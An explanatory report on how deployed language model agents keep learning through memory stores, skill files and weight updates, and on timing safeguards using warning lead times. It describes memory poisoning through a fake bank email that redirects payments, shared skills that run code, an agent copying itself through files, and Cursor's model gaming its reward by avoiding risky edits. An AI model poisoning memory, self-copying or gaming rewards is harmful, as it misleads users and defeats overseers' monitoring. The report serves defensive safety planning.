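# Warning times for continual learning in language model agents, and the safeguards each kind needs

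## Three ways a deployed agent can keep learning

Continual learning in a language model agent is a lasting change in a deployed system's behavior that comes from its own experience in use. It can happen by three routes. The agent can store what it learns in a memory it consults in later sessions, in instruction files it loads for particular tasks, or in the numerical parameters of its underlying model. Developers and regulators mostly test a system before release, but a system that keeps learning may stop behaving as it did in the tests. Each route needs its own safeguard, and every safeguard takes time to build. Whether a safeguard is ready in time therefore depends largely on lead time, the time between the first public sign that a developer is pursuing a route and the first release to outside users.

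### Agents and their frozen weights

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Its output depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets during training by adjusting them repeatedly to fit a large body of examples. An agent is a language model with software that lets it act. The software passes the model's output to tools, such as a file system, a browser or an email account, then returns the results to the model and repeats this until the task is complete. The model works only from its weights and the text in its context window, which holds a limited amount. A session is a stretch of work within one context window.

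Suppose an agent of this kind is the office assistant at a small design studio, where it drafts the invoices. One client, Marlow, wants its purchase-order number at the top of every invoice, a separate line for each project, and 45 days to pay instead of the studio's usual 30. The office manager corrects the assistant's first draft, and the second comes out right. A month later, the assistant makes the original mistakes again. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, each session starts with a fresh context by default, and whatever the agent built up in the last session is gone.

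The weights carry nothing over either. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life of a model in four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers collect feedback and train new versions on it, but they release those versions at intervals and test each one first. Freezing the weights helps safety because the model that a government institute tests is the model that people use, and the results hold until the next version. Updating the weights is also risky because neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge when they train on new material, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The Initiative points out that a model's training to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so updates could erase that too.

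### Three levels and three routes

The most useful existing classification comes from Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a preprint of 2026. They distinguish three levels by asking what part of the system changes:

- In-context continual learning: the system accumulates information over the turns of one session and loses it when the session ends. The assistant's corrected second draft belongs at this level.
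- Storage-based continual learning: the system writes to an external store and reads from it in later turns or sessions, while the weights stay fixed.
- Parameter-based continual learning: the system's own parameters change after deployment in response to experience.

Pacchiardi and colleagues call a system with none of these mechanisms "frozen". Let *z* be the system's internal state after a given turn of a given session, including its past inputs, memories and weights. The system draws its answer to an input *x* from a probability distribution p(· | *z*, *x*). In a frozen system, *z* stays at its starting value, so the same question always has the same distribution of answers. If *z* can change, two studios that bought identical assistants in January may get different invoices from the same request in June. Testing the released version covers only the starting point, so Pacchiardi and colleagues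 want evaluators to study the whole course of a system's behaviour.

In-context learning falls outside continual learning as defined above, because its effects end with the session. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), an agent benchmark, similarly requires experience to update the model's parameters, the persistent state of the harness (the software around the model), or both. The distinction is clear enough for an assistant that starts afresh with each task, but it would be less clear for a session that ran for months.

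Pacchiardi and colleagues put both chatbot memory and "agent skills" in the storage level, which is right by their criterion because both sit outside the weights and survive the session. But people building safeguards need to keep them apart. A memory usually records a fact or a preference, whereas a skill file is a procedure, often executable and often shared. A false note about Marlow misleads the agents that retrieve it, while a bad skill file can run a program on the computer of everyone who installed it. Splitting the storage level in two gives the three routes: retrieval memory, skill files and model weights.

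### Retrieval memory

A retrieval memory is a store of notes or records outside the model. An agent writes to it in one session and reads from it in later ones. In the studio, after the manager's correction, the assistant might save a line of text: "Marlow: purchase-order number at top, one line per project, 45 days to pay."

In Anthropic's version, which was still in beta in November 2026, the store is a collection of text documents that the agent sees as a folder. The agent reads and writes them with its ordinary file tools. When a session begins, the software adds a short description of each attached store to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any request. Next month, the assistant sees from this description that a store of client preferences exists, and it opens the note on Marlow. This adds the note's text to the context window without changing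 the model.

Developers can also read, correct or delete any memory through a web console or a programming interface. They can attach a memory store to a session as read-only or as writable, which is the default. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a company-wide store that agents can only read, alongside a store for each user that they can also change. Every change saves a copy of that version, attributed to the session if an agent made it, so a developer can easily undo a mistake by writing the old text back in. Anthropic may delete old versions after 30 days, except for recent versions of notes still in use, so developers need to export any others they want to keep longer.

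*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) says that external memory is easy to write and interpret, but that its contents must be retrieved each time they are used. A correct note has no effect in a session where the agent fails to look it up, and the agent can also retrieve a note where it doesn't apply. Mint's October 2026 opinion piece, *How to handle an AI agent that outgrows its mandate*, describes an agent that applies one client's rule to another, or defaults to the cheapest vendor because someone once mentioned a budget. In Diário de Notícias' *O teu agente sonha?*, from November, an agent mistakes a commercial exception for a rule and records it in shared memory, and the next day other agents apply it to every customer. These examples are illustrations, not documented incidents, but none requires unusual technology or an attacker.

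An attacker could use the same path. Suppose the assistant reads an email that appears to come from the studio's bank and saves the new account number it gives for all future invoices. Weeks later, Marlow's next payment goes to the email's sender. This is memory poisoning, which means planting false or hostile content in an agent's memory so that it affects later sessions. The main safeguards for retrieval memory are poisoning defences, which check what enters the store and what the agent may do with it afterwards.

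### Skill files

A skill file is a saved file of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to do a type of task. Anthropic introduced the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and published it as an open standard on 18 December 2025. *What are skills*, on the standard's Agent Skills site, defines a skill as a folder containing a SKILL.md file with a name, a description and instructions. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents.

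After six months of invoices, the design studio's assistant has worked out a routine: it pulls the hours from the timesheets, groups them by project, checks the purchase-order number, runs a short program to calculate the tax, and fills in the template. The manager asks it to save the routine as a skill. Anthropic similarly advises users to have Claude capture its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill as they work.

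The agent loads the skill in stages. At startup, it loads each skill's name and description, which take about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill, according to Anthropic's *Skills overview*. When a request matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions, and it opens the other files only if the task needs them. It can run a script without loading its text into the context window, which saves space but means the model may execute code it has not read in that session.

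Many skill files involve no learning. Anthropic lists its own skills, those from partner companies such as Notion and Figma, those that administrators deploy across an organisation, and those that users create. A procedure that a person writes from scratch is closer to ordinary software. A skill counts as continual learning when its content comes from the agent's own work, as the invoice routine does, even if a person helps. In 2025 Anthropic said it hoped agents would eventually create, edit and evaluate skills by themselves.

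Anyone who has the folder can read the instructions, but checking a script takes someone who can read code. Deleting the file removes one copy. Sharing makes removal harder, because a skill can work on any platform that adopts the standard. If the studio passes its invoice skill to four partner firms and then finds an error in the tax program, it has to find out who holds which version and which invoices the program has already processed. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on agents that learn after release, raises a related but more distant worry that an agent could copy itself without stealing any model weights if everything it has learned is stored in files. The essay still rates opaque shared memories as the greater danger.

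A skill can also go wrong without being edited, because its environment changes. *When Agent Skills Go Stale* (Soatto, 2026) compared the reuse of skills before and after such a change, across four task settings and two models. Skills that had been helpful could cut task performance by over 10 percentage points, or raise the cost of execution by nearly 40%, relative to having no skill. In some cases the success rate held steady and only the savings shrank, which a team tracking only success rates would miss. If Marlow moves to a new invoicing portal, the studio's skill may keep following the steps for the old one. Soatto had some success replaying checks from earlier successful runs and repairing only the parts that no longer fit, but somebody can maintain a skill only if they know it exists and where it came from. The main safeguard for skill files is an audit trail, a tamper-evident record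 of who or what wrote, changed, approved and used each one.

### Weight updates

A weight update changes the model's parameters after release, using data gathered in use. Suppose the assistant's vendor collects corrections from thousands of offices and trains the model on them. The next month, the assistant puts Marlow's purchase-order number at the top without opening a note or a skill. It may also start to do the same for clients who never asked.

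Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, already works this way with its model Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. It is a cycle of reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape the model's behaviour. Cursor collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current model and converts users' responses into reward signals. It then calculates an adjustment to all the weights and tests the result for regressions. If the tests go well, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights). The cycle takes about five hours. In live comparisons using Composer 1.5, the measure of agent edits that persisted in users' code rose by 2.28%, and the measure of dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but a company that can repeat the cycle several times a day has good reason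 to pursue them.

This may not count as continual learning as Pacchiardi and colleagues define it, because they exclude new version releases from a provider. Each Composer checkpoint is frozen while it serves users, so Cursor has a very fast series of releases. I would not rely on that distinction for safety purposes, because the data come from use, the change lasts, and people outside the company have only five hours to test a version before the next one replaces it.

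Nobody can read a weight update like a note, because the lesson about purchase-order numbers is spread across many weights along with everything else the model has learned. *Panini* (2026), which proposes a memory system outside the weights, observes that storage in parameters offers no built-in way to trace an item to its source or retract it selectively. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative likens deleting a harmful document to fixing a reference, and removing a harmful pattern from the weights to brain surgery that nobody yet knows how to do reliably. A developer who has kept an earlier checkpoint can restore it, but this also discards the good lessons learned since then, for every customer who shares the model.

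The model may learn things that nobody meant to teach it. At one point Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because the reward system did not penalise it for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling, and changed the reward. Similarly, an invoicing model could gradually start to round hours differently from the version the vendor tested, which is drift, or it could come to aim for invoices that clients do not dispute instead of correct ones, which is goal change. The main safeguard for weight updates is monitoring for both drift and goal change.

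### Systems that mix the routes

Real systems can use more than one route. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* predicts that some memories will stay as text and others will end up in weights, depending on which is more efficient. Commercial products already offer early ways to move what an agent has learned from one form to another. Anthropic offers "dreaming" sessions that consolidate the scattered notes in a memory store into a new store, leaving the original intact. The studio's invoice skill began as a series of corrections in ordinary sessions.

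In *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) propose using an agent's stored memories to update its weights. While the agent interacts with the outside world, it saves experience to a long-term memory and retrieves what it needs. At rare intervals, between tasks, it replays those memories and distils the useful part into the core model, which then depends less on retrieval. They argue that infrequent updates would limit forgetting, while the memory handles quick adaptation. The paper presents a framework and a research agenda, and does not report a working product.

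Such a design makes safeguards harder because a mistake can remain after its source is deleted. In March, the false bank account number from the earlier example is only a note, which the manager could delete. In April, the assistant copies it into the invoice skill, which the partner firms install, and in June the vendor trains on the resulting invoices. Deleting the note in July changes neither the skill nor the weights. To trace the damage, the vendor would need a record of which notes went into which skills and which sessions went into which update. By then, a 30-day history of the memory store would no longer go back to March.

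## How to tell whether a warning comes early enough

A warning comes early enough if there is still time to put the safeguard in place once observers have decided that the warning is real. To check this, start with the lead time, *L*, and subtract two other periods. The confirmation delay, *C*, is the time observers need to notice an indicator, or sign, and decide that it is real. The preparation time, *P*, is the time needed to build, test and put in place the safeguard. The margin, *M*, is whatever remains:

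M = L − C − P

If the margin is negative, the safeguard is late by that many days.

Flood engineers already do the first half of this subtraction. Dotson and Peters (1990), in *Hydrologic Aspects of Flood Warning*, measure the maximum potential warning time from the first rain to the start of flooding. No town can use all of it, because the town would have to sound the alarm every time it rained. Engineers therefore subtract the time it takes to recognise a flood. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (1996) divides this delay into the time to observe the storm, collect the data, prepare a forecast and send out the warning. Carsell, Pingel and Ford (2004), in *Quantifying the Benefit of a Flood Warning System*, attribute the extra time a flood warning system provides to faster work on steps like these. Similarly, people who watch AI developers have to spot a change in a developer's documentation,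 check that it isn't left over from an abandoned test, judge what it means and tell the people who build safeguards.

Suppose a sign appears 120 days before a developer releases an agent with a new kind of memory. Observers take 20 days to confirm it, and the defence against memory poisoning then takes 150 days to build. The margin is 120 − 20 − 150 = −50 days, so customers use the agent for 50 days without the defence. Even if observers confirmed the sign immediately, the defence would be 30 days late.

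Suppose instead that the safety team had already done 90 days of the work, choosing a design and writing the attack tests, before any sign appeared. The remaining preparation would take 60 days, and the margin would be 120 − 20 − 60 = +40 days. So *P* should count only the work left when observers confirm the sign.

### Why an average lead time misleads

An average lead time can hide the cases in which a warning came too late. Suppose five past releases had lead times of 30, 45, 90, 180 and 300 days, and a team needs 100 days, 20 to confirm a sign and 80 to prepare. The warning would have come early enough for only the last two releases. For the first three, the safeguard would have been 70, 55 and 10 days late. Yet the average lead time is 129 days, 29 more than the team needs.

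The two long lead times pull the average up, and 200 spare days before one release don't help the customers of another. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers gives similar advice about floods. When warning times vary widely, many floods may come with far less warning than average, so a planner may do better to choose a value below the mean.

How much lower depends on how often the team can accept being late. To be ready in four of these five cases, it would have to finish within 45 days of the sign, which leaves 25 days for the work after confirmation. With only five cases, the next lead time could easily be shorter than all of them. The share of past cases with a positive margin, together with the number of cases, is more informative than an average.

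### Acting sooner means more false alarms

Observers can shorten the confirmation delay by acting on weaker evidence, but then they will be wrong more often. Thompson and Gibbins (2026) surveyed and interviewed practitioners who release disaster aid based on forecasts. They list confidence versus lead time as one of three main trade-offs in designing such systems.

Dotson and Peters measured this trade-off on a small creek near Hastings, Nebraska, using 29 years of flow records. They defined a flood as a flow above 300 cubic feet per second at a downstream point, which happened 16 times. They then used the records to test a rule that would have triggered a warning whenever the flow at an upstream gauge passed 200 cubic feet per second. The flow passed that level in all 16 floods and another 29 times when no flood followed, so only 16 of 45 warnings, or 36%, would have been right. Ten of the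 floods would have come with at least an hour's notice, but in two the warning would have come only after the flood had begun.

A higher trigger makes the warnings more reliable but later. At about 350 cubic feet per second, 70% of warnings would have been right, but the share of floods with at least half an hour's notice would have dropped from 69% to 53%. Another gauge on the same creek could also reach 70% reliability, but with half an hour's notice for only 31% of floods. The comparison between gauges is more encouraging for an AI observer because it means a better indicator can give more notice at the same reliability, while adjusting the trigger on a poor indicator only trades reliability against notice.

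False alarms also make people more likely to ignore future warnings, as Dotson and Peters point out. A safety team that has twice dropped its other work for a product that never appeared will probably take longer to confirm the next sign, even if it is real.

### When an uncertain sign justifies the work

How sure, then, should a team be before it starts? Weather forecasters have a simple rule for this, which Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain for someone who can pay for a precaution now or risk a larger loss later. Such a person should act when the probability of the event, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the cost of the precaution. Forecasters write the threshold as C/L, but those letters already stand for confirmation delay and lead time, so let *K* be the cost of preparing, *D* the loss that preparing would avoid, and *p* the probability of release. The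 rule is then:

Prepare when p > K / D

Suppose a monitoring system costs $2 million and would avoid $20 million of damage. The threshold is 2/20, or 10%. If a sign is as reliable as the Nebraska gauge, with a 36% chance that a release follows, the expected saving is $7.2 million and the team should start work. If a rumour implies a 5% chance, the expected saving is $1 million and the team should wait for better evidence. A sign can therefore justify the work even if it is usually wrong. The rule also partly answers the objection that continual learning is too hard to predict, because the team needs only a rough probability, not a date.

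But the loss avoided depends on the margin. Suppose the system is ready in time in only two cases of five, as in the record above, and a late system avoids nothing. The expected loss avoided after a release then falls from $20 million to $8 million, and the threshold rises from 10% to 25%. In practice the threshold would lie between those two figures, because a late system still protects people from the day it starts running.

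Sometimes the base rate, meaning how often the event happens in general, is enough to justify preparing without any warning sign. Palmer and Richardson describe a strategy that uses only this rate. If 30% of comparable developers release a given kind of learning each year, and the team's threshold for preparing is 10%, the team should already prepare. A sign that raises the probability to 60% doesn't change whether to prepare, though it may change how urgently. Forecasters score a forecasting system by how much it improves on the base-rate strategy, which scores 0, while perfect foresight scores 1. An accurate indicator can therefore score 0 for a team that should have started preparing anyway.

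Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, works out how many false alarms are worth accepting. In his example, the event has a 1 in 30 chance of occurring each time and the precaution costs a tenth of the loss. A regulator that watches 30 developers and expects one to release this year would face similar odds. His formula implies that acting on a warning beats doing nothing only if the warning is more than about 3.2 times as likely to appear before an event as when no event is coming. A warning of exactly that strength raises a 1 in 30 chance to 10%, which is the threshold the cost-loss rule gives.

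Stephenson then takes a hypothetical forecasting system and varies how readily it warns. The average loss is lowest when the system gives a false alarm in 8% of the cases without an event, and it then catches just under half of the real events. Keeping the very large losses as small as possible means accepting false alarms in 23% of such cases, and the system then catches about three-quarters of the events. For the regulator with 30 developers, that is about seven false alarms instead of two. Anyone who worries mainly about rare, severe harm has good reason to accept the extra five.

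These calculations depend on numbers that nobody knows well. Palmer and Richardson have to assume that even human suffering can, in principle, have a numerical value. Thompson and Gibbins distinguish the quantifiable uncertainty in a forecast from the possibility that the forecasting system itself is wrong. With five past releases to learn from, the second problem is probably larger. A rough check is to halve the forecast probability and see whether the decision changes. At 18% instead of 36%, the monitoring system above is still worth building if it is sure to be ready on time, but not if it has only a 40% chance of that and would be useless if late.

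### Telling the routes apart

An early, reliable indicator can still leave a team unsure what to build. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers warns against carelessly using the same sirens for tornadoes and flash floods. People who hear a tornado siren should go to the basement, which is a dangerous place in a flash flood.

A job advertisement for a "continual learning engineer" has the same weakness. It could refer to retrieval memory, skill files or weight updates, and a defence that checks what enters a memory store does little about drift in the weights. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the advertisement implies a 20% chance of release within a year for each route. A team with a 10% threshold for poisoning defences and a 25% threshold for weight monitoring should start on the poisoning defences and wait on the monitoring. If the team later finds a setting named "memory store" in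 the developer's software, the probabilities might move to 70% for retrieval memory and 5% each for skill files and weight updates. The probability of weight updates would then be much further below the 25% threshold, even though a release of some kind has become more likely.

Each indicator needs a separate probability for each route. A team given a single figure for "continual learning" could build the wrong safeguard, or build all of them at several times the cost.

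### Two biases in the record of past signs

People remember the signs that were followed by a release. After a launch, a journalist or researcher can search the archives and find a job advertisement from a year earlier that seems to have given the plan away, but nobody writes about the ten similar advertisements that came to nothing. Anyone who studied only the 16 floods in the Nebraska record would find that the gauge had passed its warning level every time, and might call it a perfect indicator because they would miss the 29 false alarms.

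Hindsight can also make the lead time look longer than it was. Once a product exists, a research paper from three years before looks like the first sign of it, although no sensible observer would have predicted the product from that paper alone. Lead time should be measured from when outsiders could have recognised the sign with what they knew then. The best protection is to log each sign as it appears, with the route it points to, a probability of release, and a date after which it counts as a false alarm.

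The other bias comes from routes that a developer has not yet released. If a sign appeared 200 days ago and no release has followed, any eventual lead time will be more than 200 days. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Leaving these observations out makes lead times look too short, because quick releases enter the record before slow ones.

Suppose the five-case record above also has two open cases, one 60 days old and one 200 days old. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for censored data, counts each case for as long as it has been observed. Of the seven cases, six went more than 30 days without a release, and five of those six went more than 45 days. The 60-day case then drops out because its outcome is still unknown. Of the four that remain, three went more than 90 days. Multiplying these shares gives an estimated chance of 6/7 × 5/6 × 3/4, or about 54%, that the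 lead time is over 100 days. The completed cases alone give 40%.

This estimate assumes that every sign eventually leads to a release. An old sign with no release may be a false alarm or the start of a very long lead time, and for a while observers can't tell which. They should therefore publish, beside any lead time, the number of signs that have had no release yet.

### Which release counts

A product can reach people in stages, and the margin depends on which stage ends the count:

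- Internal use: the developer's own staff use the system for real work.
- Research preview: a limited set of outside users gets early access.
- Public beta: the wider public or any customer can try it, while the developer still treats it as unfinished.
- General availability: the developer offers it as a finished product to all the customers it is meant for.

Developers don't use these labels consistently, and some skip stages, so recording who could use the system on a given date is safer than recording what the developer called it. The table below extends the first example, where the safeguard is ready 170 days after the sign (20 days to confirm the sign and 150 to build the safeguard).

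| Stage | Days after the sign | Margin in days |
|---|---:|---:|
| Internal use | 40 | −130 |
| Research preview | 120 | −50 |
| Public beta | 165 | −5 |
| General availability | 240 | +70 |

The sign and the safeguard are the same in every row. A developer that counted to general availability could truthfully report a margin of 70 days, even though preview users had gone 50 days without the safeguard. Lead time as defined above ends at the first release to outside users, which here is the research preview. Outsiders can usually date that release, but they may never learn when internal use began.

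For some harms, though, a warning needs to come before internal use begins. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on testing practice among AI developers, misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only after wide release, while a model that takes unanticipated actions or deceives its testers could cause harm before any release. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, likewise treats some of the main threats as possible before public deployment. To poison an agent's memory, an attacker has to get content in front of it, which may be hard until outsiders have access, unless staff let the agent read email from outside. Drift and goal change need no attacker, so for weight updates, counting the margin to the first outside release may overstate the time available.

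A limited release can also be part of the preparation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a release to a small group of trusted partners first, with general availability planned for the following weeks. OpenAI later wrote that it had used the preview to test its defences with partners and expert organisations and to strengthen them before the broader launch. Fewer people were exposed during that work. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that being able to modify a deployment quickly helps mainly with risks that grow gradually. It offers much less protection against sudden, severe harm. For example, a payment to a false bank account may be gone before anyone changes the product.

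### How long evaluations take

Testing is one part of preparation time for which published figures exist. The Frontier Model Forum's report covers three kinds of test for dangerous capabilities:

- Relative capability assessments compare a new model with earlier ones, mostly on automated benchmarks. Developers can finish them within days.
- Bottleneck assessments check whether a model has particular skills that experts think stand between a would-be attacker and severe harm. For models near a level of concern, they take from a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive the model, or longer if the first results call for more investigation.
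- Threat simulations act out large parts of a scenario, for example by giving novices a series of laboratory tasks with and without the model's help. The Forum gives no duration for them, but calls them extremely resource-intensive and doubts that developers can run them for every model.

Outside evaluators work within the time that developers give them. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release, but this does not show that four weeks were enough. Evaluators can also run out of time to test the final safeguards, because developers may still be changing them shortly before launch. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with deep technical expertise, was unable to properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5.

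These figures are a poor substitute for *P* because they measure how long it takes to run tests, not to design, build and install a defence. The Forum's report leaves out methods for testing whether new safeguards work, as well as monitoring after deployment, where most of the work on continual learning lies. In the example with a preparation time of 150 days, a two-week assessment would take up less than a tenth of that time.

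The figures also depend on the model not changing while people test it. At Cursor's update rate, customers could be using a model 67 updates newer than the tested version by the end of a two-week assessment.

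## Signals that come many months before release: research, forecasts, hiring and data terms

The earliest signs of continual learning can appear more than a year before a release, but they are a poor guide to when the release will come and often to which method it will use. On 7 November 2025, Google announced a design for models that keep updating their own weights. By 26 November 2026, 384 days later, no product based on it appears to have reached outside users. A team could have built a safeguard that takes a year in that time, but only if it had trusted the announcement enough to start almost immediately.

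### From paper to product

Retrieval memory and skill files have both gone from research to product. *Continual Learning Exam* traces them to agents that researchers began building in 2023 to keep written lessons from past feedback or save skills for reuse. Anthropic introduced its skill format in 2025, so skill files took between one and three years. Retrieval memory took less than three years, since ChatGPT users were comparing its memory feature with earlier versions by August 2025.

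These lead times depend on which paper they are counted from. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* dates retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up text in an outside database, to 2020 work by Meta researchers that at first interested mostly academics. Counting from 2020 adds three years to the lead time, although few people then could have predicted an agent's memory store from that work.

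Weight updates have a longer list of papers and fewer products. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, treat a model as a set of learning problems that run at different speeds. A standard language model has only two speeds: its context changes constantly, and its weights stay frozen. Nested Learning adds a chain of memory blocks between these extremes. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, define a block's frequency, *f*, as the number of times it updates while the slowest block updates once. If the slowest block updates every *N* steps, any other block updates every

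N / f

steps. With *N* at 1,000, a block with a frequency of 10 adjusts its weights after every 100 steps. Fast blocks follow the current material, and slow blocks protect older knowledge from being overwritten.

Google's test model, Hope, did better than a standard model at predicting text and at common-sense reasoning. Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI at IBM, said in a company interview that the results did not resolve the problem of forgetting. He also gave a commercial reason for delay, saying that customers trust a model partly because its weights stay the same. If he is right, a developer could have a working method for years without wanting to sell it.

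The sleep paper proposes a schedule for moving knowledge between the blocks. While "awake", the model takes in new material through its fast blocks. While "asleep", it activates spare parameters in a slower block and trains them to reproduce what the faster block has learned. It then generates practice data and trains on that too, a stage that Behrouz and colleagues call dreaming. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, a column for search marketers, points out that the experiments used small open models and that the new facts came from documents, not from users' conversations. Google gave no timeline for deployment and did not say how much computing the method needs.

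Titans, also from Google, attaches a small memory module that updates its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, from MIT EECS, describes SEAL, in which a model writes its own training data from new information and then updates its weights by training on that data. The table gives the number of full months from each project's first public date to 26 November 2026.

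| Research | First public | What changes | Months without a known product |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Titans | December 2024 | Weights of a small added module | 22 |
| SEAL | 12 June 2025 | The model's weights, using data it wrote | 17 |
| Sleep framework | September 2025 | Newly activated weights in slower blocks | 13 |
| Nested Learning | 7 November 2025 | Blocks of weights, at different speeds | 12 |

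These numbers are lower bounds on the lead times, unless no product ever follows. A Search Engine Journal columnist sets a sensible deadline for Google's work. If no Google model announcement mentions periodic updates or something similar within roughly 18 months (by about May 2028), the columnist will treat the sleep framework as only a research direction.

### How research misleads

The sleep framework has three possible starting dates. A version of the paper appeared on OpenReview, a site where researchers post papers for review, in September 2025. The preprint followed in June 2026, and Google Research's blog post *The sleep framework* publicised the work on 27 October 2026. An observer who followed only Google's blog would have lost about 13 months of warning. Turing Post's *Continual Learning Is Back, and It’s About to Put Models to Sleep* noted that another paper on sleep in language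 models came out on 25 May, eight days before Google's preprint, and took the timing as a sign that continual learning was back at the centre of research. The timing is weaker evidence of that because Google's work was already eight months old when the other paper came out.

The same term can also refer to different ways of learning. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) reports on research that Anthropic published on 6 November about "dreaming". Anthropic's dreaming revises Claude's notes, while Google's changes the weights. A team that searched for the word and responded to Anthropic's announcement by building weight monitoring would have built the wrong safeguard. Anthropic also offers dreaming to customers, so the research gave little early warning for retrieval memory.

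Some papers describe models whose weights change but which do not learn from use. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers at the University of Illinois and five other universities gave a model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and a set of graded maths problems. Its best edit raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. The preprint, dated 16 November 2026, had not been independently replicated ten days later. It makes weight editing look more feasible, but is weak evidence of whether a company will train on its customers' work.

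The opposite error is to miss a product because it doesn't use the new research. Cursor already uses fairly ordinary reinforcement learning to update its coding model from live use. Someone waiting for a commercial version of Nested Learning would have had no warning of Cursor's updates.

In October and November 2026, no frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general models) appears to have announced weight updates from live use. The closest announcements were Google's post on sleep, which describes research, and Anthropic's work on dreaming, which concerns notes. A developer could be updating weights this way internally without saying so.

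### What benchmarks can show

A benchmark gives every system the same tasks, so its scores are easier to compare than claims in separate papers. A paper by the UK AI Security Institute lists continual learning after deployment as one of eight indicators of progress against the current limitations of AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, rates the ability to absorb new facts and skills on the fly as especially valuable to measure, but found few existing metrics for it. Two benchmarks from the autumn of 2026 begin to provide them.

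*Continual Learning Exam* has 120 tasks from professional work, each with five levels. An agent must pass one level to unlock the next, and later levels draw on what it learned earlier. The best system, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels even when it could revise failed work after feedback. No system completed all five levels in more than 23.3% of tasks. Feedback and a second attempt raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and software.

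All of those systems had frozen weights. If next year's score is 70%, the improvement could come from better notes, better skill files or a more capable model that needs to learn less. None of these would mean that weight updates were closer. Anthropic's dreaming research includes an example of the last possibility, from the video game *Pokémon Red*. After about 10,000 steps, the older model Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files of notes and won one badge. Fable 5, released in 2026, had written ten files and won four badges. Both could write to the same kind of folder, but the newer model was much better at deciding what to record.

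Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, separate learning from existing ability by running each system twice, once normally and once with everything it has learned wiped before each puzzle. The puzzles ask for the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. A wrong answer costs one point, as does asking for an example, and failing a puzzle costs 16. If *U*₀ is the average cost with learning wiped and *U* the cost with it kept, the share saved is

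S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

After a run of 200 puzzles, Lenton and colleagues measured how much the system's learning reduced the points it used, both on new versions of familiar puzzles and on kinds it had never seen. If a system uses eight points with its learning wiped and six with it kept, the reduction is 25%.

Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, saved 3% on familiar puzzles when it kept its own notes with expert guidance, a result that could be chance. When Lenton and colleagues instead trained its weights to imitate a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, it saved 57% on familiar puzzles and 29% on new ones. With guided notes, GLM-5.3 Flash saved 74% on familiar puzzles but only 7% on new ones, and the 7% could also be chance. So notes can work well for a job the agent has done before, but weight updates may help more with a new one.

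This is some evidence that developers have a reason to want weight updates, especially since training on several users' puzzles together improved the results on new ones. But the trained model copied a stronger model that had expert guidance, and a company at the frontier may have no stronger model to copy. Lenton and colleagues also tried policy-gradient training, in which a model learns from rewards, and self-distillation, in which it learns from its own outputs, but neither worked. The results concern small models and puzzles, and they don't account for the reasons a company might wait, such as cost and the loss of a fixed version to test.

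The useful number for an observer is the gain from learning in each route, with the model held constant, because a rising overall score doesn't show which route will ship.

### Public statements and forecasts

Staff at AI labs can see unpublished work, so their statements may contain information that papers don't, but they also have products to promote. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Transformer dates the remark to August, though it also appears elsewhere with a July date. Amodei didn't say when or how the problem would be solved, so almost any later event would be consistent with his remark.

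His colleague Sholto Douglas made a more specific prediction in December 2025, that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With about five weeks of 2026 left, Anthropic had a memory product in beta and had published its research on dreaming, but had apparently not announced weight updates from live use. If notes count as continual learning, Douglas was right that the technology would advance, but "solved" is hard to defend when the best score on a test of learning at work is 47.7%. If he meant weight updates, nothing public supports the prediction yet.

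In February 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, predicted that skills and context would mostly solve continual learning, that the result would be "plenty good enough", and that this would be clear within the year. He reasoned that because developers release better models every few months, a company that had trained its own lessons into a model's weights would have to repeat the work each time or stay a model behind. Notes and skill files can move to the new model. Events have so far supported his prediction about the method, but benchmark results don't support "plenty good enough".

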